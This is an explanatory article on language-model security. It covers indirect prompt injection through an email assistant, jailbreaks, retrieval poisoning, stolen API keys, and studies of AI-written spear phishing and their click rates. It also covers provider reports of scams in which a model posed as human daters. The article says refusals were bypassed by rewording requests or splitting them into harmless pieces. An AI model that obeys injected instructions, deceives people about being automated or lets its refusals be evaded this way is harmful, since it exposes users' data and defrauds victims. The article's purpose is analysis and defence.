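# Language models and security: phishing, misinformation, prompt injection and data leakage

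## The language model as a tool for attackers and as a target

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. A program that does this well can also answer questions, draft letters and act on instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. LLMs matter to computer security because people who commit fraud or spread propaganda can use them to write deceptive messages quickly and cheaply. Outsiders also have a motive to manipulate the models themselves, because they often have access to private files and accounts.

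### An assistant that reads email

Most of the risks occur in one ordinary product. Suppose a company gives an office worker a language-model assistant that reads and summarises her incoming mail and can send replies in her name.

The model works on tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of one. For a sequence of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, it computes the probability $P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n)$ of every possible next token. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the calculation again. A reply of a few sentences takes perhaps a hundred rounds.

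The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers (billions of them in a large model) that the developer sets by training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual stages of training. In pre-training, the developer uses a huge and uneven mass of internet text to adjust the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that came next in the text. The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. The developer therefore trains it further on a much smaller set of good answers, then has people compare answers and trains the model toward the kind they prefer. This later training also curbs harmful output. The weights normally don't change after release. They hold general patterns of language and a good deal of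 knowledge, and they can also hold particular passages of the training text closely enough for the model to reproduce them, which is called memorisation.

None of that training was about this worker, so the model gets all its information about her from the context window, which is all the text it reads when producing an answer. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) lists what the window typically contains, and the email assistant's has all of it. The system prompt comes first and gives the developer's standing instructions, such as to summarise politely and never send attachments outside the company. It is followed by the conversation with the worker so far, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and the text of the new email.

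Retrieval adds more text to the context window. When a worker asks what a supplier promised in March, a search program finds the relevant old messages and copies them in, and the model answers from them. This lets a company change what its assistant can draw on without retraining the model, and it also puts text from many different authors into one sequence of tokens.

The model still produces only text. It can send mail because the software around it checks its output for requests in a particular format, such as one to send a reply to a given address. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the context window and runs the model again. A language model connected to tools in this way is called an agent, and the loop can run many times before the worker sees anything.

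### Threat models and attack surfaces

The safety of such an assistant depends on who is attacking it. Security specialists therefore write down a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what they know and can do. The attack surface is every place where an attacker could put something into the system or get something out.

Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities that an attacker of a generative system may have. With query access, an attacker can put questions to the model, as any user of a public chatbot can. With resource control, an attacker can alter documents or web pages that the model will later read. Training data control extends to the text the model is trained on, and model control to its weights. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing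 about its internals and works through its ordinary interfaces. Vassilev and colleagues describe black-box attacks as the most practical. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system holds up in the worst case.

In the email assistant example, a stranger has no login at the company, and so no query access, and doesn't know which model the company uses or how the system prompt is worded. But anyone who has the worker's address has resource control, because they can send her an email for free and the assistant will read it.

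The attack surface of an email program without a language model includes attachments, links and the login page. The text of a message can deceive the user, but it can't control the program. If a model reads the mail, the text can also influence what the software does, so every sentence in every incoming message becomes part of the attack surface.

The damage a prompt injection can do depends on the assistant's tools, so it can differ between two products that use the same model. If the assistant can only summarise, a manipulated answer misleads one reader. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the company Pillar Security, thinks the practical risk has shifted because an agent with tools can turn one successful manipulation into a chain of real actions.

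### Amplification and new vulnerability

Language models create two distinct security problems. Attackers can use a model against people, which amplifies abuse that existed before the model. They can also attack the model itself or the system built around it, exploiting a vulnerability that adding the model created.

*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers AI both as a tool for attackers and as a target. GAO finds that AI magnifies the reach and impact of traditional cyberattacks, for instance by producing high-quality phishing content, and that generative AI brings new risks that can expand the attack surface. In a clear example of the first effect, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread attack in February 2026, reportedly getting into devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents.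 The devices had weak passwords and no second login step, weaknesses that are older than language models.

The two questions require different evidence. Judging amplification means comparing what attackers achieve with a model to what they achieved without one. A fluent fraudulent email is weak evidence of amplification if clumsy ones worked nearly as well. A new vulnerability often has no earlier version to compare with, so the useful evidence is the attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach their goal in a given test) and what the attacker gains from a successful attack.

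A single message to an office worker can involve phishing, misinformation, prompt injection and data leakage. Suppose the message claims to come from a supplier and asks her to confirm the company's bank details through a link. This is phishing, a deceptive message meant to make the recipient click, pay or reveal something. If the sender has tailored it to her, with the right names and a real order number, it is spear phishing. A language model may have written the message, but the target is the worker, and the attack doesn't have to involve her own AI assistant.

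The message also links to a false news story saying that the supplier's bank has collapsed. The story is misinformation, which is false or misleading content of any origin. It is also disinformation if whoever spreads it knows it is false. Here too, a model may have made the text easier to produce, and the target is a human reader.

Further down, where the worker is unlikely to notice, the same email contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward certain messages to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the attack works without the worker believing or clicking on anything. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows text as an instruction when it should only process it as material. It is indirect prompt injection because the text arrives in content from a third party. Vassilev and colleagues give nearly the same example, in which a model in an email client forwards mail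 to an inbox the attacker controls. They also describe a more harmful version, in which the model sends similar malicious emails to everyone in the user's contacts, so that the attack spreads like a worm.

In this case, the attacker wants the private data that the assistant holds or can reach, namely the mailbox, the retrieved documents and the system prompt. Injection is one way to extract that data. It can also leak without an attacker, for example through a fault at the provider that stores the conversations. The model's weights are a separate source of leaks, since a model can reproduce memorised text that has nothing to do with this company.

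Phishing and misinformation are mostly existing threats that language models amplify, while prompt injection and data leakage are mostly new vulnerabilities that the models introduce. Jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its own rules, can involve both, because a fraudster may need one before a commercial model will help with a scam. Even then, the model's developer has to deal with the jailbreak, and the recipient's employer has to deal with the scam email.

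### Two unclear cases

An API key is a secret string that identifies a paying customer to a model provider. Criminals steal these keys and run models on the victim's account, a practice that security companies call LLMjacking. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* explains that they do this because commercial providers look for abuse and close the accounts behind it, and because paying for their own access would leave a trail for investigators. Criminals also resell hijacked access. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a campaign that Pillar Security traced to one such seller, with around 35,000 recorded attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026.

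Someone who steals a key to a language model is after the model but, as Hatagale of the security firm SecureLayer7 points out, only borrows the victim's access and does not break the model. Auth0, a company that sells login systems, likewise treats the practice as a new form of the old theft of cloud credentials. That seems right, since a thief with a stolen key to rented servers would do much the same thing, and the usual protections for secrets apply. What the thief then does with the model, such as writing scam messages, is amplification. Auth0 notes that a key may also give access to a company's internal prompts or sensitive data, so the theft can expose more than computing time, though the weak point is still the key.

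Web pages written to mislead chatbots are harder to classify. An attacker publishes false claims mainly so that a chatbot will retrieve them and repeat them to its users. If a page contains hidden commands, it is clearly indirect prompt injection. But if it contains only false statements, the chatbot produces the result the attacker wanted while finding and summarising sources as its developer intended.

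Vassilev and colleagues treat this as an attack on the system. In their terms, the attacker uses resource control to violate the system's integrity, making it produce output that serves the attacker's aims. They cite experiments on poisoning the documents a retrieval system searches. In one, a single crafted document caused several kinds of bad output. These were researchers' demonstrations, and planting a document in a test collection is probably easier than getting a page on the open web into a chatbot's answers.

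Attackers who plant false claims for chatbots to repeat are using a new method to cause an old harm, which is that people come to believe something false. The attacker gains nothing unless people trust the chatbot's answer, so this case needs evidence on both how often chatbots repeat planted claims and how readers respond to them. I think the distinction between amplification and new vulnerability is still useful as two questions to ask about each case, since some cases involve both.

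### The OWASP and NIST classifications

Two public classifications come up constantly in this field. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list of ten risks. OWASP (2026) describes its subject as the most critical security risks facing applications powered by language models. The first edition appeared in 2023 and the current one, the third, in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order, and each risk has a counterpart in the email assistant:

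| Rank | Risk | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | The assistant obeys an instruction in an incoming email |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A reply to an outsider includes a confidential contract |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The assistant can send mail unsupervised, though the worker needs only summaries |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | The company builds on a plug-in that someone has tampered with |
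| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone plants harmful examples in the training text |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | A flood of requests runs up the company's bill |
| 7 | Misinformation | A summary states something false |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | An outsider gets the assistant to reveal its system prompt |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Retrieval returns messages from a colleague's mailbox |
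| 10 | Improper output handling | The mail program runs code contained in the assistant's output |

The list has no entry for phishing because it is for people who build applications, and a scam email that a criminal writes with a model is not a flaw in an application. For the same reason, "misinformation" here fits false information that an application gives its users better than it fits propaganda campaigns.

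Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment. For 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to sort, according to its co-chair Steve Wilson, quoted on ReversingLabs' company blog. The records did not always match the vote. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection kept first place although relatively few recorded incidents involve it. Neither measure is conclusive, because databases contain only what somebody noticed and reported, and specialists may give extra weight to the attacks they find most interesting. Michael Bargury, whose security company Zenity backs the project, argued in OWASP's announcement (2026) that the judgment and the records match most clearly on excessive agency.

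NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks on generative systems by the attacker's goal and then by the capability the attack requires, without ranking them. Three of the goals are standard in computer security: to stop legitimate users from getting service, to make the system produce what the attacker wants, and to extract restricted information. The fourth, misuse enablement, is to get around the limits an owner has placed on a model's output, which includes jailbreaking. Under this scheme, an email that makes the assistant forward the worker's mail is an indirect prompt injection that requires resource control and aims to compromise privacy. The taxonomy leaves conventional cyberattacks, including those on the platforms that run the models, to older classifications. It therefore excludes stolen API keys, as well as the phishing email, which doesn't attack a machine learning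 system.

OWASP and NIST are both paying more attention to agents. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that excessive agency rose to third place as developers gave models more tools, and that OWASP has had a separate top ten for agents since December 2025. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of its next edition, which focuses on attacks on agentic systems and adds an index for them. The draft also uses the label "SI", for super intelligence, where the older text has "AI". NIST is accepting comments until 18 December, and the March 2025 edition is still the latest final version.

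## How well phishing written by language models works

Researchers test phishing much as companies test their own staff. They send people a deceptive but harmless email and measure the click rate, which is the share of recipients who click the link. To find out what a language model adds, they compare the click rates of groups sent different emails, such as ordinary phishing and messages written by a model. Two experiments published in 2026 tested spear phishing that a model wrote without human help. The click rate was 54% in one and about 10% in the other. Most of that gap probably comes from who the recipients were and what they had been told.

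### Early comparisons with human writers

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, recruited 112 people at a university and sent each an email offering a Starbucks gift card. The control group got an existing phishing email, and a second group got one written by GPT-4. A third group got an email that the researchers wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making deceptive messages credible and relevant. The fourth group got an email written using both GPT-4 and the V-Triad.

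The click rate was 19–28% for the control email, 30–44% for GPT-4's, 69–79% for the V-Triad email, and 43–81% for the combination. The lower figure in each range counts all recipients, while the higher one excludes those who neither clicked nor answered the follow-up survey, because they may never have read the email.

GPT-4 beat a stock phishing email but did worse than specialists, a result now mainly of historical interest. Each group had about 28 people and a single text, so small details could matter a lot, such as the logo and recipient's name in the V-Triad email. Every email also had a footer naming the study, and participants had signed up expecting marketing emails and a gift card.

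A much larger test soon followed. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, worked with a university's security team to send simulated phishing to 9,129 employees. Lateral phishing comes from inside the organisation, typically from a hijacked account, so these emails bypassed the filters. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote one email for each of three stories:

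| Story | Clicks, human writer | Clicks, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor asks for information on professional development | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| The university takes reservations for solar eclipse glasses | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| An unfamiliar colleague offers a remote job | 4.5% | 4.8% |

Overall, GPT-4's emails had a click rate of 12.2% and the professional's had 10.9%, with nearly all of the difference coming from the eclipse email. The story mattered far more than the writer, since the supervisor's request got more than four times as many clicks as the job offer.

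### Full automation against human experts

GPT-4 only wrote the text in these experiments. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built a tool that also automated the other steps: it searched the web for information about each target, compiled a profile, then wrote and sent a personalised email. GPT-4o did most of the research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the writing. The profiles were accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases.

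The researchers randomly divided 101 people into four groups. Of those sent the control email, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that the researchers could correct. The researchers concluded that the automated emails worked about as well as the experts' email.

The groups are too small to establish that. The published rates correspond to 3 of 26 people in the control group, 13 of 24 in the expert group, 14 of 26 for full automation and 14 of 25 with human help. A common way to express the uncertainty in such a rate is the 95% Wilson confidence interval:

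$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ the number of people and $z = 1.96$. For 14 clicks from 26 people, the interval runs from 35% to 71%. For the control group it runs from 4% to 29%, so the advantage over ordinary phishing is clear. But the model's click rate could be as much as 28 percentage points above or below the experts' rate.

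The expert emails were also a weaker benchmark than they might seem. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, about a research project broad enough to suit most academics, while the model wrote a separate email for each person. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link mistakenly extended over the rest of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients (73%) clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13 (38%). The sample is too small to show that the error increased clicks, but the difference makes the experts' overall click rate of 54% an unreliable estimate of what experts can achieve.

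### A field test on university staff

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested spear phishing on the staff of TU Braunschweig, a German university. They searched the web for each of 7,741 email addresses and found public information for 4,010.

Of these people, 3,310 got an email personalised by small open language models, which an attacker could run privately. The models condensed the top five search results into a profile, picked a plausible outside sender, such as a conference organiser, and wrote the message. Another 100 got an email that a senior researcher personalised by hand, using the same set of senders and the same kind of information. The remaining 600, and everyone without public information, got a generic email, either a password-reset message adapted from the university's earlier phishing training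 or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

The models' spear phishing drew 330 clicks from 3,177 delivered emails, or 10.4%. The hand-written spear phishing drew 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails, or 24.2%, and the generic emails had a click rate of about 4%. Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the models, but they calculated that figure from emails sent and the other rates from emails delivered.

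The comparison between the researcher and the models is unusually direct, because both wrote individual emails to randomly chosen people from the same pool. The researcher had five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write, and got 2.3 times the models' click rate. The 95% interval for the hand-written emails, 17% to 34%, is well above the models' rate. Czybik and colleagues treat the researcher's result as an upper bound for stronger models, but such models could do better than one person with seven minutes per email.

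### How much personalisation adds

The paper's headline claim is that personalisation by language models almost triples the click rate. The ratio, 2.74, is the click rate for all spear phishing (354 of 3,276) divided by the rate for all generic phishing (144 of 3,653). The spear phishing total includes the researcher's 24 clicks, and without them the ratio is 2.6.

A larger problem is that about 85% of the people who got generic emails had no public profile, while everyone who got spear phishing had one. The paper's appendix gives the counts needed to separate them:

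| Recipients | Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With public profile | Personalised by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| With public profile | Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| With public profile | Generic, by model | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| With public profile | Generic, by hand | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| No public profile | Generic, by model | 1,471 | 47 | 3.2% |
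| No public profile | Generic, by hand | 1,635 | 65 | 4.0% |

People without a public profile clicked on 3.6% of generic emails, and people with one clicked on 5.9%, perhaps partly because some of the addresses without a profile belong to people who rarely read their mail. Among people with a profile, the models' spear phishing was clicked 1.8 times as often as generic phishing, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 2.5. Compared with only the generic email written by GPT-4o, the ratio falls to 1.5, and the interval just includes 1, meaning no difference.

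Even the 1.8 figure doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. The personalised emails were mostly about academic business such as conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones were about a password and a survey. Bethany and colleagues found that changing the story can change the click rate fourfold, with no personalisation beyond the basics. The staff had also seen password-reset emails in earlier training. The 1.8 therefore measures the combined effect of personal details, a more suitable topic and a better-matched sender. It is still useful, because an attacker benefits from all three.

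### Why one study found 54% and another 10%

The participants were in very different situations. The 101 people in the study by Heiding and colleagues had volunteered, for a $5 gift card or donation, to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. They had also given their affiliation and field of work, which helped the tool find the right person. An unexpected email about their research was therefore roughly what they had agreed to receive.

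The university staff hadn't volunteered for the exercise. A week before the first phishing email, the university announced a training exercise, sent staff material on how to spot phishing, and told them to delete suspicious messages without clicking any links. It also ran such exercises regularly, and two in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. Czybik and colleagues regard their own rates as a lower bound because, in an earlier field experiment, people clicked more when nobody had warned them.

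The control groups support this explanation. Ordinary phishing got clicks from 12% of the volunteers and about 6% of staff with a public profile, so the volunteers seem to have been readier to click on anything. The two studies don't clearly disagree on how much the model improved on ordinary phishing. The improvement among the volunteers was 4.7-fold, but with so few people the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 14, which overlaps the interval of 1.2 to 2.5 for the university staff.

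Differences between the models probably explain part of the remaining gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the strongest models of 2024, and the tool kept searching until it had enough information. The university study used models with only 3 to 14 billion weights and a fixed number of web pages. ChatGPT produced better profiles when the researchers tried it on a few consenting people, but they didn't measure clicks. Developers have since released far more capable models, so neither study is a good guide to what a current model could do.

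Email filtering can't explain why the university's rate was lower. The university exempted the researchers' emails from its spam filter at their request, which can only have raised the number of people who saw them. The exemption probably made little difference, since the filter flagged 1 of 3,949 emails in a separate test. Heiding and colleagues had no exemption, but they reworded or dropped control emails that filters blocked. Their 12% rate for ordinary phishing therefore covers only emails that reached the inbox. Counting blocked emails as failures would lower that rate and increase the model's advantage.

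### Why richer profiles did not help

Among the university staff, the third with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3% of the models' personalised emails, compared with 12.7% for the third with the shortest profiles and 12.1% for the middle third. This is surprising, because more public information should give a model more to work with.

People with long profiles clicked on 5.5% of generic emails, the same rate as people with short profiles, so they weren't much more careful in general. Personalisation by the models barely raised their click rate.

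Czybik and colleagues think the models handled long profiles badly. With little information, a model repeated the few facts it had and wrote a short, specific email. With a lot, it paraphrased more and drifted off topic, losing the details that should have made the email convincing. They measured this by comparing the words in the source text, the profile and the email. The profiles did drift further from their sources when there was more text to summarise, but the evidence from the emails is weaker. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one, a difference that could hardly have halved the click rate. The share also tends to fall as a profile gets longer, because an email only has room for so many words.

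In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 US workers to judge phishing emails written by GPT-4o. The workers knew the emails were simulated phishing. The least personalised emails mentioned only the workplace, while the most personalised could also use the person's name, job, duties, a coworker and a shared project. The workers said they would open the link in 31.9% of answers about the least personalised emails and 43.0% of answers about the most personalised.

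These are stated intentions, but the participants' explanations help explain the university result. They mentioned personal details as a reason for trust 220 times and as a reason for suspicion 109 times. Details that matched the person's work made an email convincing, while wrong or vague ones made it suspicious. One participant who didn't write lesson plans got a message about them. The participants in this survey had supplied the facts themselves, so the model's information was mostly accurate. The university study's models had to extract facts from web pages, and they sometimes mixed up people with similar names. A longer profile gives a model more facts to use but also more chances to get one wrong.

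The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Academics with a large public presence probably get many unsolicited invitations to conferences and collaborations, and may have learned to ignore them. The generic emails were about other things, so they wouldn't show this habit. To test this, researchers would need to send the same people personalised emails on different topics.

### Cost per click

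A model may be the better choice for an attacker even if its emails are less convincing than a person's, because it is cheap. Czybik and colleagues generated 4,010 emails at $0.03 each. They spent about $20 on web searches and estimated that 50 hours on a rented processor would cost $100. A researcher needed 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails.

The table gives the cost of the researcher's time at two hourly wages from the economic analysis by Heiding and colleagues: the US average of $34.55 and a global average of $2.25.

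| | Models | By hand, US wage | By hand, global average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 3,310 | 100 | 100 |
| Clicks | 330 | 24 | 24 |
| Total cost | $99 | $403 | $26 |
| Cost per click | $0.30 | $16.80 | $1.09 |

The models' clicks were 56 times cheaper at the US wage and nearly 4 times cheaper at the global average. Writing by hand would only be cheaper at a wage below about 62 cents an hour. (The paper elsewhere gives a budget of $150 for the 3,310 emails, which would raise the models' cost to 45 cents per click.)

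These figures leave out the cost of building the system. Heiding and colleagues estimate that their tool took 260 hours to build, worth $16,120 at an engineer's wage. An attacker who paid that much would have to send about 9,800 emails, and get about 980 clicks, before automation became cheaper than paying someone the US wage to write them by hand. Automation therefore suits attackers who send a lot of email or can get the software from someone else.

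Phishing written by language models suits attackers less when the list of targets is short. With 100 targets, the models' emails would get about 10 clicks for $3, and the researcher's would get 24 clicks for $403. The 14 extra clicks cost about $29 each at the US wage. That is a poor deal if the targets are ordinary consumers, but a very good one if they can approve large payments.

Heiding and colleagues make the stronger economic claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns. They count 15 minutes of work for each recipient of the control email and 30 minutes for each recipient of the expert email. But the experts wrote a single email for their whole group, and criminals send ordinary phishing in bulk. In their 2023 paper, the same 15 minutes covered all 112 recipients. The 2026 figures therefore greatly overstate the cost of phishing without AI. The comparison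 with individually researched emails is better supported, since the researchers timed themselves on four targets and needed about 34 minutes for each.

### What a click does not show

An attacker gains little from a click alone. The victim usually has to do something else, such as enter a password, and the attacker then has to get past any second login step and use the account before anyone notices. Neither of the 2026 experiments measured these later steps.

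Bethany and colleagues found that 463 of the 1,052 employees who clicked (44%) went on to enter data. About half of those who clicked on the supervisor's request did so, compared with less than a quarter of those who clicked on the job offer. Two emails with the same click rate can therefore differ a good deal in the harm they might do. The 44% is an upper limit on the share who gave away real passwords, since some people may have typed in something false.

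Some people also click without being fooled. At the German university, 19 people who had clicked on one of the models' personalised emails rated how much they agreed that they had suspected something was wrong. Their average answer was 3.6, where 5 meant strong agreement, and they rated curiosity highest among their motives. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but it suggests that the click rate includes some people who would have stopped at a login page.

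Heiding and colleagues found no credible conversion rates for phishing, so they estimated revenue from clicks using rates from legitimate marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale. Their revenue estimates are proportional to this rate, so the uncertainty is more than tenfold.

A click rate can also understate the danger, because it describes a single campaign and real attackers can keep trying. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of one company for 15 months and sent each up to eight simulated phishing emails. They counted clicks separately from dangerous actions, such as entering a password. By the end, 3,747 employees (25.4%) had taken a dangerous action at least once.

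An attacker may need only one victim to get into an organisation, and Czybik and colleagues argue that this makes cheap spear phishing especially attractive. Needing only one victim also makes the higher click rate of personalised emails less important, at least in large organisations. If recipients decide independently, a generic email with a 5.9% click rate has a 95% chance of getting at least one click from 50 people, and a personalised one with a 10.4% click rate has a chance of more than 99%. With ten recipients the chances are about 45% and 67%, so personalisation matters most when an attacker targets a small group.

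## Phishing and fraud in the field, and the defences that still work

Most public evidence on how criminals and spies use language models comes from the companies that run the models, which can examine a customer's requests once they suspect abuse. In the cases these companies have published, models do much of the setup, writing and translation, but people still choose the targets and step in when a scam needs a real person's face.

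### An espionage group's phishing

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which the company calls GTG-20006, used Anthropic's model Claude to spy on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies and drone makers. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group.

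Besides writing the email, phishers have to find and register plausible domain names, set up servers, send the messages and watch for victims who respond. GTG-20006 built AI workflows for all of these steps. It also used AI to compile target lists from public sources, sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data and rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the workflows' instructions. Across its cyber cases, Anthropic found that people still set the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen.

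The group stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. That alone is weak evidence that language models made the group more effective, because state hackers broke into such organisations long before the models existed. The stronger evidence is that people had little routine work left to do, although Anthropic doesn't estimate the hours saved. Very little of the routine work involved persuasive writing, so click-rate experiments wouldn't measure most of the benefit to the attacker.

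### Dating scams and fake lawyers

A romance scam normally needs someone to chat with each victim for days or weeks, which limits how many victims one worker can handle. Anthropic found a China-based studio that had largely removed this limit by running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played about three quarters of the people users could match with. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude produced roughly 2.36 million messages, or up to 94 per person on average. Users paid to keep chatting, and the studio had instructed Claude never to admit that the personas were automated.

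The studio also hired real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, so that the apps seemed genuine. When these workers sent messages, a smaller model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a less automated scam called "Date Bait", which very likely operated from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write social media ads for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted the men who responded and sent them to Telegram, where human staff took over much of the conversation. The staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed victims to pay for increasingly expensive "tasks". The scammers also used ChatGPT for office work, such as translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff and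 writing daily reports on how much each victim might still pay.

A second network, "False Witness", posed as at least six law firms that recovered money for scam victims. It used ChatGPT to produce advertisements and a fake bar association card, but its most common request was for translation, including replies in "American English". It then charged the victims upfront fees, but they never got their money back.

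In both scams, the model helped staff communicate with victims who didn't share their language. It did less to help them find victims. OpenAI thinks that targeted advertising was a key reason people responded to Date Bait, and that how a scam reaches people matters a great deal however much AI it uses.

### What the evidence can show

Cases reported by model providers are the best evidence of how attackers use models, because investigators can see the individual requests. But these cases can't show how common such use is. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical. A provider also sees only activity on its own service, and a criminal who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately leaves no record with any provider.

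The cases are also poor evidence of harm. OpenAI believes that Date Bait was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but it bases this mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Those messages suggested an income of thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI couldn't verify.

Security vendors see far more attacks but usually have to guess whether AI was involved. In its *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2025) says it stopped $4 billion of fraud and scams in a year, "many likely aided by AI content". In a graphic on the same page, it drops the "likely" and calls many of the schemes "AI-enabled". Microsoft doesn't say what share involved AI or how it identified those schemes. It also sells protection against these attacks, so it has an interest in making the threat look large.

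Microsoft's records of actual break-ins are more useful. Phishing and other social engineering (tricking people into giving access) accounted for 16% of the initial break-ins its response team investigated in the year to June 2024, and 16% again the following year. (Microsoft's report gives 28% elsewhere, apparently on a different basis.) The total number of attacks may still have grown, but the steady share gives no sign that language models made deception more common relative to other methods of breaking in.

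Official figures count complaints and reported losses regardless of the technique the criminal used. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received around 115,000 phishing complaints in 2019 and 300,000 in 2023, according to Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They call this an increase of over 200%, but their figures show a rise of about 160%. ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, so criminals didn't have it for most of this period.

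Loss figures can show that fraud is growing, but they rarely record whether AI was used, and victims often can't tell. They also leave out losses that nobody reports. Official sources can still confirm parts of a provider's account. For instance, the FBI's public warning about the fake law firms supports OpenAI's claim that the scam was real, but it doesn't show how much ChatGPT contributed.

### The 54% click rate attributed to Microsoft

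Discussions of AI phishing constantly cite the 54% click rate that Microsoft's report gives for AI-automated phishing emails, compared with 12% for "standard attempts". Microsoft didn't measure these rates itself. A note later in the same paragraph cites the 2024 preprint by Heiding and colleagues, an early write-up of their experiment on 101 volunteers, in which 14 of the 26 people sent AI-automated emails clicked.

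Readers could easily and mistakenly assume that the 54% figure describes Microsoft's customers, because the company screens 5 billion emails a day and the note comes two sentences after the figure. A shorter summary from Microsoft lists the 54% next to a statistic on 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts, which the company did monitor itself.

News coverage then credited the result to Microsoft. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* presented it among the findings of Microsoft's report. The full headline of PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* also says that AI phishing beats "human ones" by that margin. In the experiment, emails by human experts had the same 54% click rate as the AI emails. The 4.5-fold difference is between the AI emails and a single control message adapted from ordinary spam.

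The figure therefore comes from one small experiment, however many reports repeat it. It can't support Microsoft's statement that phishing became more efficient over the previous year, because the experiment didn't observe any criminals.

### Defences that weaken and defences that hold

The standard advice on phishing has long been to look for spelling mistakes, clumsy grammar and vague greetings. These signs are now much less useful because a model can write fluent, specific text in many languages for a few cents. Filters that match the wording of known scams also work less well when every recipient gets a different message. When filters blocked control emails in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, it was often because people had already reported the text or links.

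A model's refusal to write phishing emails has a similar weakness because it depends on the request looking malicious. Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused when asked openly but helped after a simple rewording, because a good phishing email can differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. Anthropic reports that in one Iranian case, Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests but did less well when the user split the work into harmless-looking pieces. The dating studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion chatbot.

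Other defences don't depend on how well the attacker writes:

| Defence | Why good writing doesn't defeat it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | The login fails on a fake site even if the user is fooled | The attacker steals a session after the user has signed in |
| Limited account privileges | A stolen account reaches only what its owner needs | The attacker targets someone with wide access |
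| Payment checks by a second channel | The confirmation doesn't rely on the email | Staff call a number given in the email |
| Sender reputation | The filter judges the history of the domain and server | The email comes from a hijacked account or a new domain |

Phishing-resistant sign-in, such as a passkey or a hardware security key, uses cryptography to tie the login to one website. The site sends a random challenge $c$. The browser adds the domain $d$ that it is actually showing, and the user's device signs both with a private key $k$:

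$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k(c, d)$$

The real site accepts the signature only if $d$ is its own domain. If the user is on a lookalike page, $d$ is wrong and the login fails. The user never sees the key, so an attacker can't talk them into typing it.

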